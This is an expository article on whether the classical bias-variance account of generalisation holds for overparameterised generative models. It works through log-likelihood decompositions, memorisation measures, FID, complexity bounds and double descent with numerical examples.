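# Does the classical bias-variance account of generalisation hold for overparameterised generative models?

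## Generative models, capacity, and training and test loss

A generative model, such as a program that writes text or draws pictures on request, learns a probability distribution from a finite set of examples and samples from it to produce new ones. Most of the theory about how trained models perform on new data was developed for a different task, prediction, in which a model maps an input to an answer. According to that theory, error on new data falls and then rises as a model grows, because a model that is too small misses real structure in the data and one that is too large fits chance features of its training set.

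The warning turned out to be incomplete for prediction. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) collected cases where error on new data peaks roughly when a model is just large enough to fit its training data perfectly, then falls again as the model grows. Modern generative models have huge numbers of parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Whether they behave the same way depends a good deal on how one defines size and which error one measures.

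### Learning a distribution

*A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk, 2021) uses the standard setup for prediction. The training data are pairs of an input $x_i$ and its answer $y_i$, and training fits a function $f$ so that $f(x_i)$ is close to $y_i$ on average. The function is a classifier if the answers are categories and a regressor if they are numbers.

In the simplest case, a generative model is trained on only the $x_i$. Lu (2026), in *Generative Models*, explains the difference by noting that there is no single best picture of a horse, only many plausible ones, some more likely than others. The model must therefore learn the whole distribution $P$ that the examples came from. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes training as searching for a model distribution, here called $q$, that minimises some measure of discrepancy from $P$.

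Four families of generative model matter for what follows.

- **Autoregressive language models** cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict each token from the ones before it. Multiplying the predictions together gives the exact probability of the whole text.
- **Diffusion models** start from examples with random noise added, and training fits a network to remove the noise. What the network learns is the score, the gradient of the log-density of the noised data. To generate, one starts from pure noise and applies the network many times.
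- **Generative adversarial networks**, or GANs, pair a generator, which turns random noise into a sample, with a discriminator, a classifier that separates generated samples from real ones. Each network trains against the other.
- **Born machines** borrow their form from quantum physics. They assign a number to every possible string, and the square of that number is the string's probability. Strings of $N$ bits need $2^N$ such numbers, so practical versions store them as a matrix product state, a chain of small matrices whose size is called the bond dimension.

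Whether researchers can compute $q(x)$ for a given example depends on the model family. They can compute it exactly for autoregressive models and matrix-product-state Born machines. For diffusion models they can usually compute only a bound, and for GANs they can compute neither, because a GAN defines its distribution only through sampling. This limits the measurements researchers can make on each family.

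### The losses, on four strings

When $q(x)$ is available, the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL): minus the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data. Over the $n$ training examples it is the training loss, and over fresh examples from $P$ it is the test loss:

$$L_{\text{train}}(q) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 q(x_i), \qquad L_{\text{test}}(q) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 q(x).$$

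The quantity $-\log_2 q(x)$ is approximately the length, in bits, of the file produced by compressing $x$ with the model. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $q$ is from $P$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{q(x)} = L_{\text{test}}(q) - H(P).$$

Here $H(P)$ is the entropy of the data, the average code length a perfect model would achieve. It doesn't depend on the model, so test loss and KL divergence rank models identically. Papers report test loss because $H(P)$ is unknown for real data. The divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $P$, and it is infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to anything that can occur.

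The empirical distribution assigns probability $1/n$ to each of the $n$ training examples (more if an example repeats) and zero to everything else. It has the lowest possible training loss.

Suppose the data are two-bit strings and the training set is 00, 00, 01, 10. We can fit three models of increasing size to it. The first has no free parameters and assigns equal probability to all four strings. The second has two parameters, the probabilities of a 1 in each position, and treats the positions as independent. The third has three parameters, enough to represent any distribution over the four strings, and fitting it gives exactly the empirical distribution.

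| | Truth $P$ | 0 parameters | 2 parameters | 3 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 9/16 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| 11 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0 |
| Training loss (bits) | 1.75 | 2.00 | 1.62 | 1.50 |
| Test loss (bits) | 1.75 | 2.00 | 1.82 | infinite |
| KL divergence (bits) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.07 | infinite |

Training loss falls steadily as capacity grows, while test loss falls and then rises sharply, because the largest model assigns zero probability to 11, a string that occurs one time in eight. The lowest possible training loss here is 1.50 bits, because a distribution has to spread its probability over all the different examples it has seen. A regressor, by contrast, can reach zero squared error. The true distribution has a higher training loss than either of the fitted models with parameters.

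Diffusion models usually train on a denoising loss instead, which measures the error in the network's prediction of the added noise. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that this loss on test data gives an upper bound on the KL divergence, so it plays much the same role.

### Capacity, and what "overparameterised" compares

Capacity is how rich a set of distributions (or functions) a model can represent. In the table it rises with the parameter count, and Belkin and colleagues treat the two as the same. This is convenient but unreliable. Dar and colleagues call parameter count a misleading measure of the complexity of what a model has learned, because regularisation (anything that holds a model back from fitting its training data fully) and redundancy in the architecture can both reduce that complexity. They treat the right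 definition as an open question. One proposal they discuss defines complexity as the size of the largest dataset that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. They object that this depends on the data and the algorithm, and measures little besides the ability to fit.

An overparameterised model has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. The interpolation threshold is the smallest capacity at which training loss reaches its lowest possible value. In the four-string example the threshold is three parameters, and it would still be three if the training set held a million strings. The model would then fit the data perfectly with far fewer parameters than training examples, so comparing the two numbers would wrongly suggest that it was too small. The example is contrived, but a similar problem arises in practice because researchers compare parameters with at least three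 different quantities, and these comparisons can lead to different conclusions about whether a model is overparameterised.

The simplest comparison is between the number of parameters and the number of training examples, which works for a regressor with one output. With several outputs, each example imposes several conditions, so it is better to compare parameters with scalar targets, the individual numbers that the model has to match. Belkin and colleagues trained a small network on 4,000 images of handwritten digits in ten classes and found the threshold at about 40,000 parameters. By the same reasoning, they estimated that ImageNet, with about a million images and a thousand classes, might need a billion parameters. A network with 100 million parameters would then have a hundred for every image but only one for every ten targets.

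The gap is wider still in diffusion models. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) uses "overparameterised" to mean having more parameters than training images. Its networks had from 29 thousand to 240 million parameters, and their training sets had from 512 to 8,192 small grey images of faces. The largest network had about 29,000 parameters per image in the largest training set. But each image is used many times in training with different noise, and the network has to predict the noise at each of 1,024 pixels. Urfin and colleagues calculate roughly 2,000 noisy versions per image for two well-known image models. At that rate, the largest training set would supply some 17 billion targets, or 70 for every parameter, so the same network would be heavily underparameterised if we counted targets instead of images.

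In the simplified model that they solve mathematically, $p$ is the number of random features rather than the number of trainable weights. Each feature has $d$ trainable weights, where $d$ is the dimension of the data, so the model has $pd$ trainable weights in total. With $n$ examples and $m$ noisings of each, there are $nmd$ targets. Test loss peaks near $p = nm$, where the number of trainable weights equals the number of targets.

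For language models, it is natural to compare capacity with the amount of training data in bits. Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, where there is nothing to learn except the strings, and estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. They give the example of such a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they estimate at around 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. Text compresses well, so the raw file size overstates the information in it, but closing that gap would take extraordinary compression. Dar and colleagues likewise do not count large-scale language-model training as a standard case of overparameterised learning. Such models often see their data only once or a few times and need not get near the lowest training loss, though they can still memorise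 a substantial amount.

### Novelty, fidelity and the usual measures

"Does well on new data" has a fairly clear meaning for a classifier, but for a generative model it covers two separate properties. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, call them novelty, meaning that the samples are not copies of training examples, and fidelity, meaning that the samples are good and follow the true distribution. A model that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity. A model that only reproduces its training examples has no novelty, although its samples have high fidelity when judged individually.

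Gili, Mauri and Perdomo-Ortiz (2023), in *Generalization Metrics for Practical Quantum Advantage in Generative Models*, find the same split between two research communities. Learning theorists ask whether a model has recovered the true distribution, while people who build generators for practical use often ask whether it produces unseen valid examples. If the training set already contains every valid example, a model can still fully meet the theorists' standard, but it can't meet the practical one because there are no unseen valid examples left to produce.

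Repetition alone doesn't prove copying, either. In the four-string example, even samples from the true distribution would repeat a training string seven times out of eight. The relevant test is whether a model's samples lie closer to the training data than fresh draws from $P$ would, and Garnier-Brun and colleagues make this comparison.

No common measure captures both qualities. Held-out likelihood, the test loss above, is the most principled because it equals the KL divergence up to a constant, but it is barely affected by copying. A model could follow $P$ half the time and output a stored training example the other half. It would still give every possible example at least half its true probability, so its test loss would be at most one bit worse than a perfect model's. An image takes thousands of bits to encode, so a one-bit difference would be hard to notice. Milder versions of this happen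 in practice. Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained diffusion models on separate sets of 1,024 faces and started them from identical noise. The models' outputs grew more similar early in training, but later drifted apart, each towards its own training set, while the test loss was still improving. Test loss also tracks visual quality poorly, as Marion and Wu point out.

That weakness is a large part of why image researchers mostly report the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It passes real and generated images through Inception-v3, an existing image classifier, and records 2,048 features for each image. It then fits a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to each set of features and computes the distance between the two. With means $\mu_R, \mu_Q$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_R, \Sigma_Q$ for the real and generated sets, the distance is

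$$\|\mu_R-\mu_Q\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_R+\Sigma_Q-2\big(\Sigma_R^{1/2}\Sigma_Q\Sigma_R^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower score is better. The score uses only means and covariances, so two very different distributions can be scored as identical, a flaw that *ROMS-IMLE* (2026) stresses. A single number also can't distinguish unrealistic samples from missing variety, so some papers add precision (how realistic the samples are) and recall (how much of the real variety they cover).

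A worse problem for this question is that FID can reward copying. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) notes that a model can reach zero distance from the training set by reproducing it exactly, and suggests that measuring distance from test data may be fairer. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) treats FID as a secondary measure for similar reasons. Switching to test data may not help much. Marion and Wu measured FID against both training and test data on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and found the two values almost equal throughout training, even as the model went from generating novel images to generating copies. The training and test sets are samples of the same distribution, so anything close to one is close to the other. *PALATE* (2025) also judges FID and similar measures generally ineffective at detecting memorisation.

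Detecting copies requires searching the training set directly. A common test finds the two training examples nearest to a generated sample and counts the sample as a copy if the nearest is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Marion and Wu instead count samples whose similarity to some training image exceeds 0.6 on the features of a copy-detection network. Neither test measures fidelity, and pure noise should pass both. The one-third rule also misses weaker effects. In the experiment on faces, it flagged fewer than one sample in a thousand on average, even as the models drifted towards their own training sets. It also misses copies of duplicated images. If an image appears twice in the training set, a near-copy is equally close to both instances, so the ratio is one and the rule does not count it as a copy. Duplicated images are among those that diffusion models are most prone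 to reproduce, according to the studies that Dar and colleagues review.

Experiments on short bitstrings avoid some of these difficulties. Gili and colleagues use problems where a rule decides which strings are valid, so they can check exactly whether each sample is valid and whether it appears in the training set. On a portfolio-selection task, their Born machines produced up to 68 times as many distinct, unseen, valid strings as the GANs. However, such tasks are very different from generating photographs or text.

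Novelty and fidelity need separate tracking because they can move in opposite directions as a model grows. When Marion and Wu varied their diffusion models from 3 million to 201 million parameters, the larger ones began copying sooner but reached better fidelity before the copying began. A single curve of performance against size could not show both effects. For each family of models, the question is therefore how test loss, bias, variance, and the novelty and fidelity of the samples change as capacity grows, with the training data and training procedure held fixed. Bias here is the error of the average model over many possible training sets, and variance is the error that comes from individual models differing from that average.

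## The classical account for a learned distribution

People use "the bias-variance trade-off" for at least three claims. The first is an identity that splits expected test loss exactly into noise, bias and variance. The second is an observed regularity that bias falls and variance rises as capacity grows, so test loss follows a U-shaped curve. The third is a guarantee, given by a family of theorems, that bounds the gap between training and test loss in terms of capacity. The identity applies to learned distributions almost unchanged. The regularity can fail even in small, old-fashioned models, and the guarantee doesn't determine whether test loss rises or falls as capacity grows.

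### The decomposition for squared error

The identity came into machine learning through Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. Fix an input $x$. Its answer $y$ is random with mean $g$, and a model fitted to a training set $D$ predicts $f_D$. Write the error as $(y-g)+(g-f_D)$ and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because $y-g$ has mean zero and a fresh $y$ is independent of the training set. This leaves

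$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[(y-f_D)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_y\big[(y-g)^2\big] + (f_D-g)^2.$$

Now average over all training sets of the same size, and let $\bar f=\mathbb{E}_D[f_D]$ be the average prediction. Splitting $f_D-g$ into $(f_D-\bar f)+(\bar f-g)$ removes the cross term in the same way:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D,y}\big[(y-f_D)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_y\big[(y-g)^2\big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(\bar f-g)^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[(f_D-\bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

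Geman and colleagues illustrate the two extremes with a curve fitted to noisy points. A curve through every point has no bias at those points, but its variance there equals the variance of the noise. A curve chosen without looking at the data has no variance and probably a large bias. The derivation doesn't involve capacity, so we can't use it to work out how the terms change as a model grows.

### The decomposition for log-likelihood

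For a learned distribution it is less obvious what "the average model" should be. Heskes (1998), in *Bias-variance decompositions for likelihood-based estimators*, takes the normalised geometric mean. If $q_D$ is the distribution learned from training set $D$, then

$$\bar q(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_D[\log q_D(x)]\big), \qquad Z=\sum_x \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_D[\log q_D(x)]\big).$$

Logarithms from here on are natural, so losses come in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For continuous data, integrals replace the sums.

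The definition rearranges to $\mathbb{E}_D[\log q_D(x)]=\log\bar q(x)+\log Z$. For any distribution $r$, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[D_{\text{KL}}(r\|q_D)\big] = \sum_x r(x)\log r(x)-\sum_x r(x)\,\mathbb{E}_D[\log q_D(x)] = D_{\text{KL}}(r\|\bar q)-\log Z.$$

Setting $r=\bar q$ makes the first term on the right vanish, so $-\log Z=\mathbb{E}_D[D_{\text{KL}}(\bar q\|q_D)]$. Setting $r=P$, the true distribution, and substituting for $-\log Z$ gives

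$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[D_{\text{KL}}(P\|q_D)\big] = \underbrace{D_{\text{KL}}(P\|\bar q)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\bar q\|q_D)\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Adding the entropy $H(P)$ to both sides makes the left side the expected test loss, and the entropy is the noise term on the right. The intermediate equation also shows that $\bar q$ is the distribution with the smallest average divergence to the learned models, because $-\log Z$ doesn't depend on $r$.

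A coin example shows why the choice of mean matters. Suppose half of all training sets lead to a model with a 0.5 probability of heads, and the other half to a model with 0.9. The ordinary mean is 0.7 and the normalised geometric mean is 0.75. If the coin is fair, the expected divergence is 0.255 nats, of which 0.144 is bias and 0.112 is variance (the parts are rounded). If the true probability is 0.75, the bias is zero and the variance is still 0.112. With the ordinary mean as the average model, subtracting the bias would leave 0.168 nats for the fair coin and 0.105 for the other, so the "variance" would depend on the true probability as well as on the spread of the models. Heskes chose the geometric mean to avoid this. The ordinary mean works for the reversed divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(q_D\|P)$, but researchers can't estimate that from a log-likelihood on observed data.

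Squared error is the special case in which each model is a Gaussian with the same fixed variance. Both versions belong to a larger family, the Bregman divergences, which are losses of the form $F(a)-F(b)-\langle\nabla F(b),a-b\rangle$ with $F$ strictly convex. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (Pfau, 2025) gives a short proof of the decomposition for all of them. *Bias-variance decompositions* (Heskes, 2025) proves that, up to a change of variables, no other continuous loss that is zero only for a perfect prediction has such a clean decomposition. Absolute error and zero-one loss, which counts misclassifications, don't have one. Cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, does have one, although *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) groups it with zero-one loss as lacking one, which seems to be a mistake.

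The one real restriction is that $\bar q(x)$ is zero if the learned model has any chance of giving $x$ zero probability. The largest model in the four-string example copies the training frequencies, and any string might be missing from a finite training set. The average of $\log q_D(x)$ is therefore minus infinity for all four strings, so $Z$ is zero and the average model is undefined. Expected test loss is infinite, and the identity is not useful here.

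*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) derives a related decomposition for the kernel score, a loss that requires only samples from the model and so can be used for models such as GANs that provide nothing else. The kernel score is a different loss, though, and the variance in this decomposition need not follow the variance above.

### An example with an exact answer

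Let the data come from a 100-dimensional Gaussian with unit covariance and mean $1/j$ in coordinate $j$. The training set has $n=100$ examples. The model is also a Gaussian with unit covariance. It estimates the first $k$ means by their sample averages and sets the rest to zero, so $k$ is both its parameter count and its capacity.

The KL divergence between two unit-covariance Gaussians is half the squared distance between their means, a standard formula that Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *On lower bounds for the bias-variance trade-off*, also use. The average model $\bar q$ is the Gaussian whose mean is the average of the fitted means: correct in the first $k$ coordinates and zero in the others. The bias is therefore half the sum of the omitted squared means. Each sample average has variance $1/n$, so the variance term is $k/(2n)$, and

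$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[D_{\text{KL}}(P\|q_D)\big] = \frac12\sum_{j=k+1}^{100}\frac{1}{j^2}+\frac{k}{2n}.$$

In any coordinate $j$, the mean squared distance of the training examples from a value $m$ is their sample variance plus $(\bar x_j-m)^2$, where $\bar x_j$ is the sample average. Replacing $m=0$ by $m=\bar x_j$ therefore lowers the training loss by $\bar x_j^2/2$. Since this reduction can't be negative, adding a parameter never raises the training loss on any training set, whether or not the parameter helps on new data.

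The table gives expected values in nats. Both losses are measured from the entropy of the data, about 141.9 nats.

| $k$ | Bias | Variance | Test loss minus entropy | Training loss minus entropy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.817 | 0 | 0.817 | 0.817 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.005 | 0.322 | 0.312 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.137 | 0.015 | 0.152 | 0.122 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.093 | −0.007 | 0.10 |
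| 30 | 0.011 | 0.150 | 0.161 | −0.139 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.500 | 1.00 |

This is the classical U-shaped curve. Adding coordinate $k$ removes $1/(2k^2)$ of bias and adds $1/(2n)$ of variance, so it reduces total error only while $1/k^2$ exceeds $1/n$. The two are equal at $k=10$, so nine and ten parameters do equally well. With 10,000 examples, the turning point would move to $k=100$ and no upward arm would be visible.

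The gap between training and test loss is $k/n$, twice the variance, because fitting chance patterns in the sample raises test loss by $k/(2n)$ and lowers training loss by the same amount. The factor of two is specific to this example. The excess test loss in the table can therefore be split in two ways. At $k=10$, the excess of 0.093 is a bias of 0.043 plus a variance of 0.050, or a training excess of −0.007 plus a gap of 0.100. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) uses the second split for language models and notes that it differs from bias and variance.

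The example also favours the classical account because its bias is exactly the loss of the best model with $k$ parameters, and so measures the error due to limited capacity. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, show that bias can differ from this error because an average of models need not belong to the class being averaged. In their experiment with regression trees, bias fell to zero although no tree of the same depth could match the true function, so a low measured bias is weak evidence that a model has enough capacity.

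### Why the trade-off is not a law

A small change to the training procedure removes the U shape from the test loss in this example. The sample average in coordinate $j$ is multiplied by $100/(100+j^2)$, the factor that minimises expected error there. This factor is close to one for the first coordinate, a half for the tenth and about 0.01 for the last. A fitted coordinate now contributes $1/(2(100+j^2))$ to the expected loss, always less than the $1/(2j^2)$ it contributes when left out. Test loss therefore falls with each added parameter and ends at 0.071 with all 100, below the best value in the table.

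Bias still falls and variance still rises, to 0.034 and 0.037 at the end, but variance never rises fast enough to make the total error increase. The class of distributions and the data are the same as before. Choosing these shrinkage factors requires knowing the true means, so this method can't be used in practice, but similar methods can. The James-Stein estimator, which Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber discuss, computes one common shrinkage factor from the data, and in three or more dimensions its expected squared error never exceeds that of the sample averages.

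Geman and colleagues first wrote that there is "often a tradeoff", but later in the same paper they put it more strongly: "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance." Their experiments with nearest-neighbour and kernel methods gave clear U-shaped curves. Their neural networks did not quite fit this pattern, because variance dipped in the largest ones. They attributed the dip to convergence problems and to stopping training early.

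Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) revisited that question in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*. They trained 50 networks at each width on resampled training sets and found that bias and total variance both fell as the networks widened, even with only 100 training images. But their total variance includes the effect of random starting weights, and only that part fell. The part due to the training sets, which the decomposition above calls variance, rose slowly and then levelled off. The result is therefore good evidence against variance growing without limit, but weaker evidence that sensitivity to the training set shrinks with network size.

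The bias-variance trade-off can fail without a large network. In *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, Curth (2024) predicts the answer at each new point by averaging the answers of its nearest neighbours among 100 training examples with five features. The model is most complex with one neighbour, and moving from one towards ten makes it simpler while reducing both bias and variance. A new point has no exact match in the training set, so its single nearest neighbour can be systematically off, and averaging several neighbours corrects some of that error. The trade-off returns when Curth tests on the training inputs with freshly drawn answers, as much of the older statistics did.

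Some trade-offs are provable, however. Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber study the recovery of an unknown smooth function from noisy observations. If the function has $\beta$ derivatives (in a suitable averaged sense) and can be large enough, then any method whose bias is not too large obeys

$$(\text{worst-case bias})^{1/\beta}\times(\text{worst-case variance}) \ge \frac{1}{8n},$$

where the bias is the square root of the integrated squared bias. With $\beta=1$, halving the bias doubles the minimum variance. No method escapes this, overparameterised or not. But the inequality compares what different methods can achieve on their hardest functions. It doesn't link variance to parameter count, and Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber say explicitly that no such link holds in the overparameterised regime. In another of their problems, estimating a long vector with few non-zero entries, a method can reach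 the best possible error rate while its variance is much smaller than its squared bias. A network could therefore obey every one of these inequalities and still improve on new data as it grows.

### What complexity bounds add

The bias-variance decomposition averages over training sets, so a single training set is not enough to compute it. Complexity bounds start from the training loss of one trained model and limit how much higher its test loss can be. They have to hold for all models in a class at once, because the model is chosen using the training data and its training loss may be low by chance.

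The best-known measure of capacity here is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For a class with VC dimension $v$ and $n$ independent examples, the version in Neal's thesis guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in the class satisfies

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{8v\log(2en/v)+8\log(4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

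The second term is an upper bound on the gap. It holds for any distribution of data, which makes it loose. With $v=100$, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, it comes to 0.71, which is nearly useless because an error rate can't exceed one. With a million examples, it falls to 0.09.

Rademacher complexity adapts to the data. Attach a random sign $\sigma_i=\pm1$ to each example $z_i$ and ask how well the best function in the class $\mathcal F$ can match the signs:

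$$\mathfrak{R}_S(\mathcal F)=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(z_i)\right].$$

For losses between zero and one, *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) gives the corresponding bound on the gap as $2\mathfrak{R}_S+3\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $\mathfrak{R}_S$ is the complexity measured on the losses. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves a bound of this type in three steps. First, the largest gap in the class barely changes when one example changes, so it stays close to its average. Next, an imaginary second sample replaces the true distribution in that average. Finally, randomly swapping examples between the two samples introduces the random signs without changing the average.

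Training loss falls with capacity and the upper bound on the generalisation gap usually rises, so their sum often has a U shape. This does not imply that test loss will rise, because test loss can fall while the bound rises. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) nonetheless concludes from a larger bound that a complex model tends to overfit. As Neal points out, predicting a rise in test loss would require a lower bound on the error of the models that people actually train.

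The Gaussian example shows how far the actual gap can fall below a bound for the whole class, although these theorems don't cover the example because its loss is unbounded. With all 100 parameters, the plain sample averages have an expected gap of 1.00 nat and the shrunken ones a gap of 0.14. Both procedures choose from the same class, so a guarantee for the whole class has to allow for the larger gap. A textbook that Neal quotes defends such bounds on practical grounds, arguing that they tend to be about equally loose for different models and can still rank them. That may often be true, but it is an empirical claim and does not follow from the theorems.

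Generative models have a further problem: log-loss has no upper limit. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) deal with this by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into each prediction. In the four-string example, giving the uniform distribution 10% of the weight would reduce the largest model's test loss from infinity to 1.95 bits.

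They also replace the capacity of the whole class with the compressed size of the particular trained model. A model that compresses to few bits can't have stored many accidental details of its training set. Their bounds improved as the models grew, up to more than 800 million parameters, because the larger models fitted well at a small compressed size. However, the heavy compression hurt the models' quality. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) eases that problem by counting tokens instead of whole documents as the data points, and extends the bounds to models with 70 billion parameters.

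Even the better bounds are loose. For a typical language model with 20 training tokens per parameter, Finzi and colleagues bound the gap at about 1.8 nats per token, when the training loss is around 2 and random guessing would give a loss of about 11. The gaps seen in practice are far smaller, at least when models are trained on the same data only a few times. Their bound also shrinks as model and dataset grow together, whereas a VC bound at a fixed number of examples grows with the model, since the VC dimension of a neural network increases with its parameter count.

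## How large regression models depart from the U-shaped curve

For many large classifiers and regression models, test loss falls as capacity grows, even past the point where they fit their training data perfectly. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard image classifiers on these labels. One network, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.8% on the test images, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. When trained on the true labels without explicit regularisation, the same network again fitted every training image but scored 86% on the test images.

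The Rademacher complexity of such networks is therefore close to its maximum, so a bound based on it is useless. Both experiments also use the same class of functions, so its capacity can't explain the difference between 86% and 9.8%.

In one experiment, Belkin and colleagues fitted 10,000 handwritten digits with weighted sums of random features, which are fixed random functions of the image. As they added features, test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability. Beyond the peak, test error dropped below its earlier minimum, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. Nakkiran and colleagues (2019) extended the finding to deep networks, as Lafon and Thomas (2021) recount in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*. In one example, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels deliberately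 wrong showed double descent as the network widened, and also as training went on. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) describes another version, in which error peaks as the number of training examples grows.

Belkin and colleagues suggested that statisticians had overlooked the pattern because they used small, fixed sets of features or regularised their models. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, replied that several people had seen it. Vallet and colleagues found it in experiments in 1989, Opper and colleagues derived part of it in 1990, and Duin published very similar curves on real data in 2000. In 1998 Skurichina and Duin improved a classifier that had as many features as training examples by adding random features. Some methods in this early work, including the linear support vector machine, showed no peak.

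### A linear model with an exact formula

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) analyses a case simple enough to solve. Each example has $p$ independent features with mean zero and variance one, so they are isotropic (they have the same variance in every direction). The target is $y=x^\top\beta+\varepsilon$, where the true coefficients $\beta$ have squared length $r^2$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. With $n$ training examples, the ratio of features to examples is $\gamma=p/n$. The excess risk is the expected squared error on a fresh example minus $\sigma^2$, the error no model can avoid.

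When $p<n$, one set of coefficients minimises the training error. When $p>n$, infinitely many sets reduce it to zero, and Hastie and colleagues take the one with the smallest length, called the minimum-norm fit. For large $n$ and $p$, the result is

$$\text{excess risk}=\begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } \gamma<1,\\[8pt] r^2\left(1-\dfrac{1}{\gamma}\right)+\dfrac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} & \text{if } \gamma>1.\end{cases}$$

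The $r^2$ term is error from signal the model fails to fit, and the $\sigma^2$ terms are error from fitting noise. Hastie and colleagues call these bias and variance, but they hold the training inputs fixed. If the inputs also vary between training sets, as in the squared-error decomposition above, part of the $r^2$ term counts as variance (0.94 of the 3.75 at $\gamma=4$ below). Under either definition, bias is zero up to the threshold and rises after it, while variance peaks at the threshold.

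The table uses $\sigma^2=1$ and $r^2=5$. Always predicting zero would give an excess risk of 5. The last column is for ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the coefficients' squared length to the training loss. The multiple is set to its best value.

| $\gamma$ | Missed signal | Absorbed noise | Excess risk | Squared length of fit | Excess risk, tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.74 |
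| 0.9 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 14.00 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10.00 | 10.45 | 14.55 | 1.98 |
| 1.8 | 2.22 | 1.25 | 3.47 | 4.03 | 2.93 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0.33 | 4.08 | 1.58 | 4.00 |

A single training example shows why the variance rises sharply and then falls. With one feature, the fitted coefficient is $y/x$, so the noise contributes $\varepsilon/x$, which is very large when $x$ is close to zero. With $p$ features, the minimum-norm fit is $xy/\|x\|^2$. The noise now contributes a vector of squared length $\varepsilon^2/\|x\|^2$, which is roughly $\sigma^2/p$ because $\|x\|^2$ is about $p$. The fit still reproduces the noisy answer exactly, but with many small coefficients.

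With $n$ examples, test error peaks near the threshold $p = n$. There, the training inputs hardly vary along some direction, so the fit needs a huge coefficient along it to reproduce the noise. New inputs vary as much along that direction as along any other, so the huge coefficient causes large prediction errors. Far above the threshold, the training inputs are long and nearly at right angles to one another, so small coefficients are enough to reproduce the noise. This also explains Skurichina and Duin's odd result, because adding useless features moved their classifier away from the threshold.

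Adding features beyond $n$ makes the minimum-norm fit miss more of the signal. The fit is always a combination of the $n$ training inputs, and on average these capture only a fraction $n/p$ of the squared length of $\beta$. In the second descent, excess risk therefore falls only to 3.47, near $\gamma=1.8$, before rising towards 5. Even this minimum is higher than the values well below the threshold, such as 1.00 at $\gamma=0.5$.

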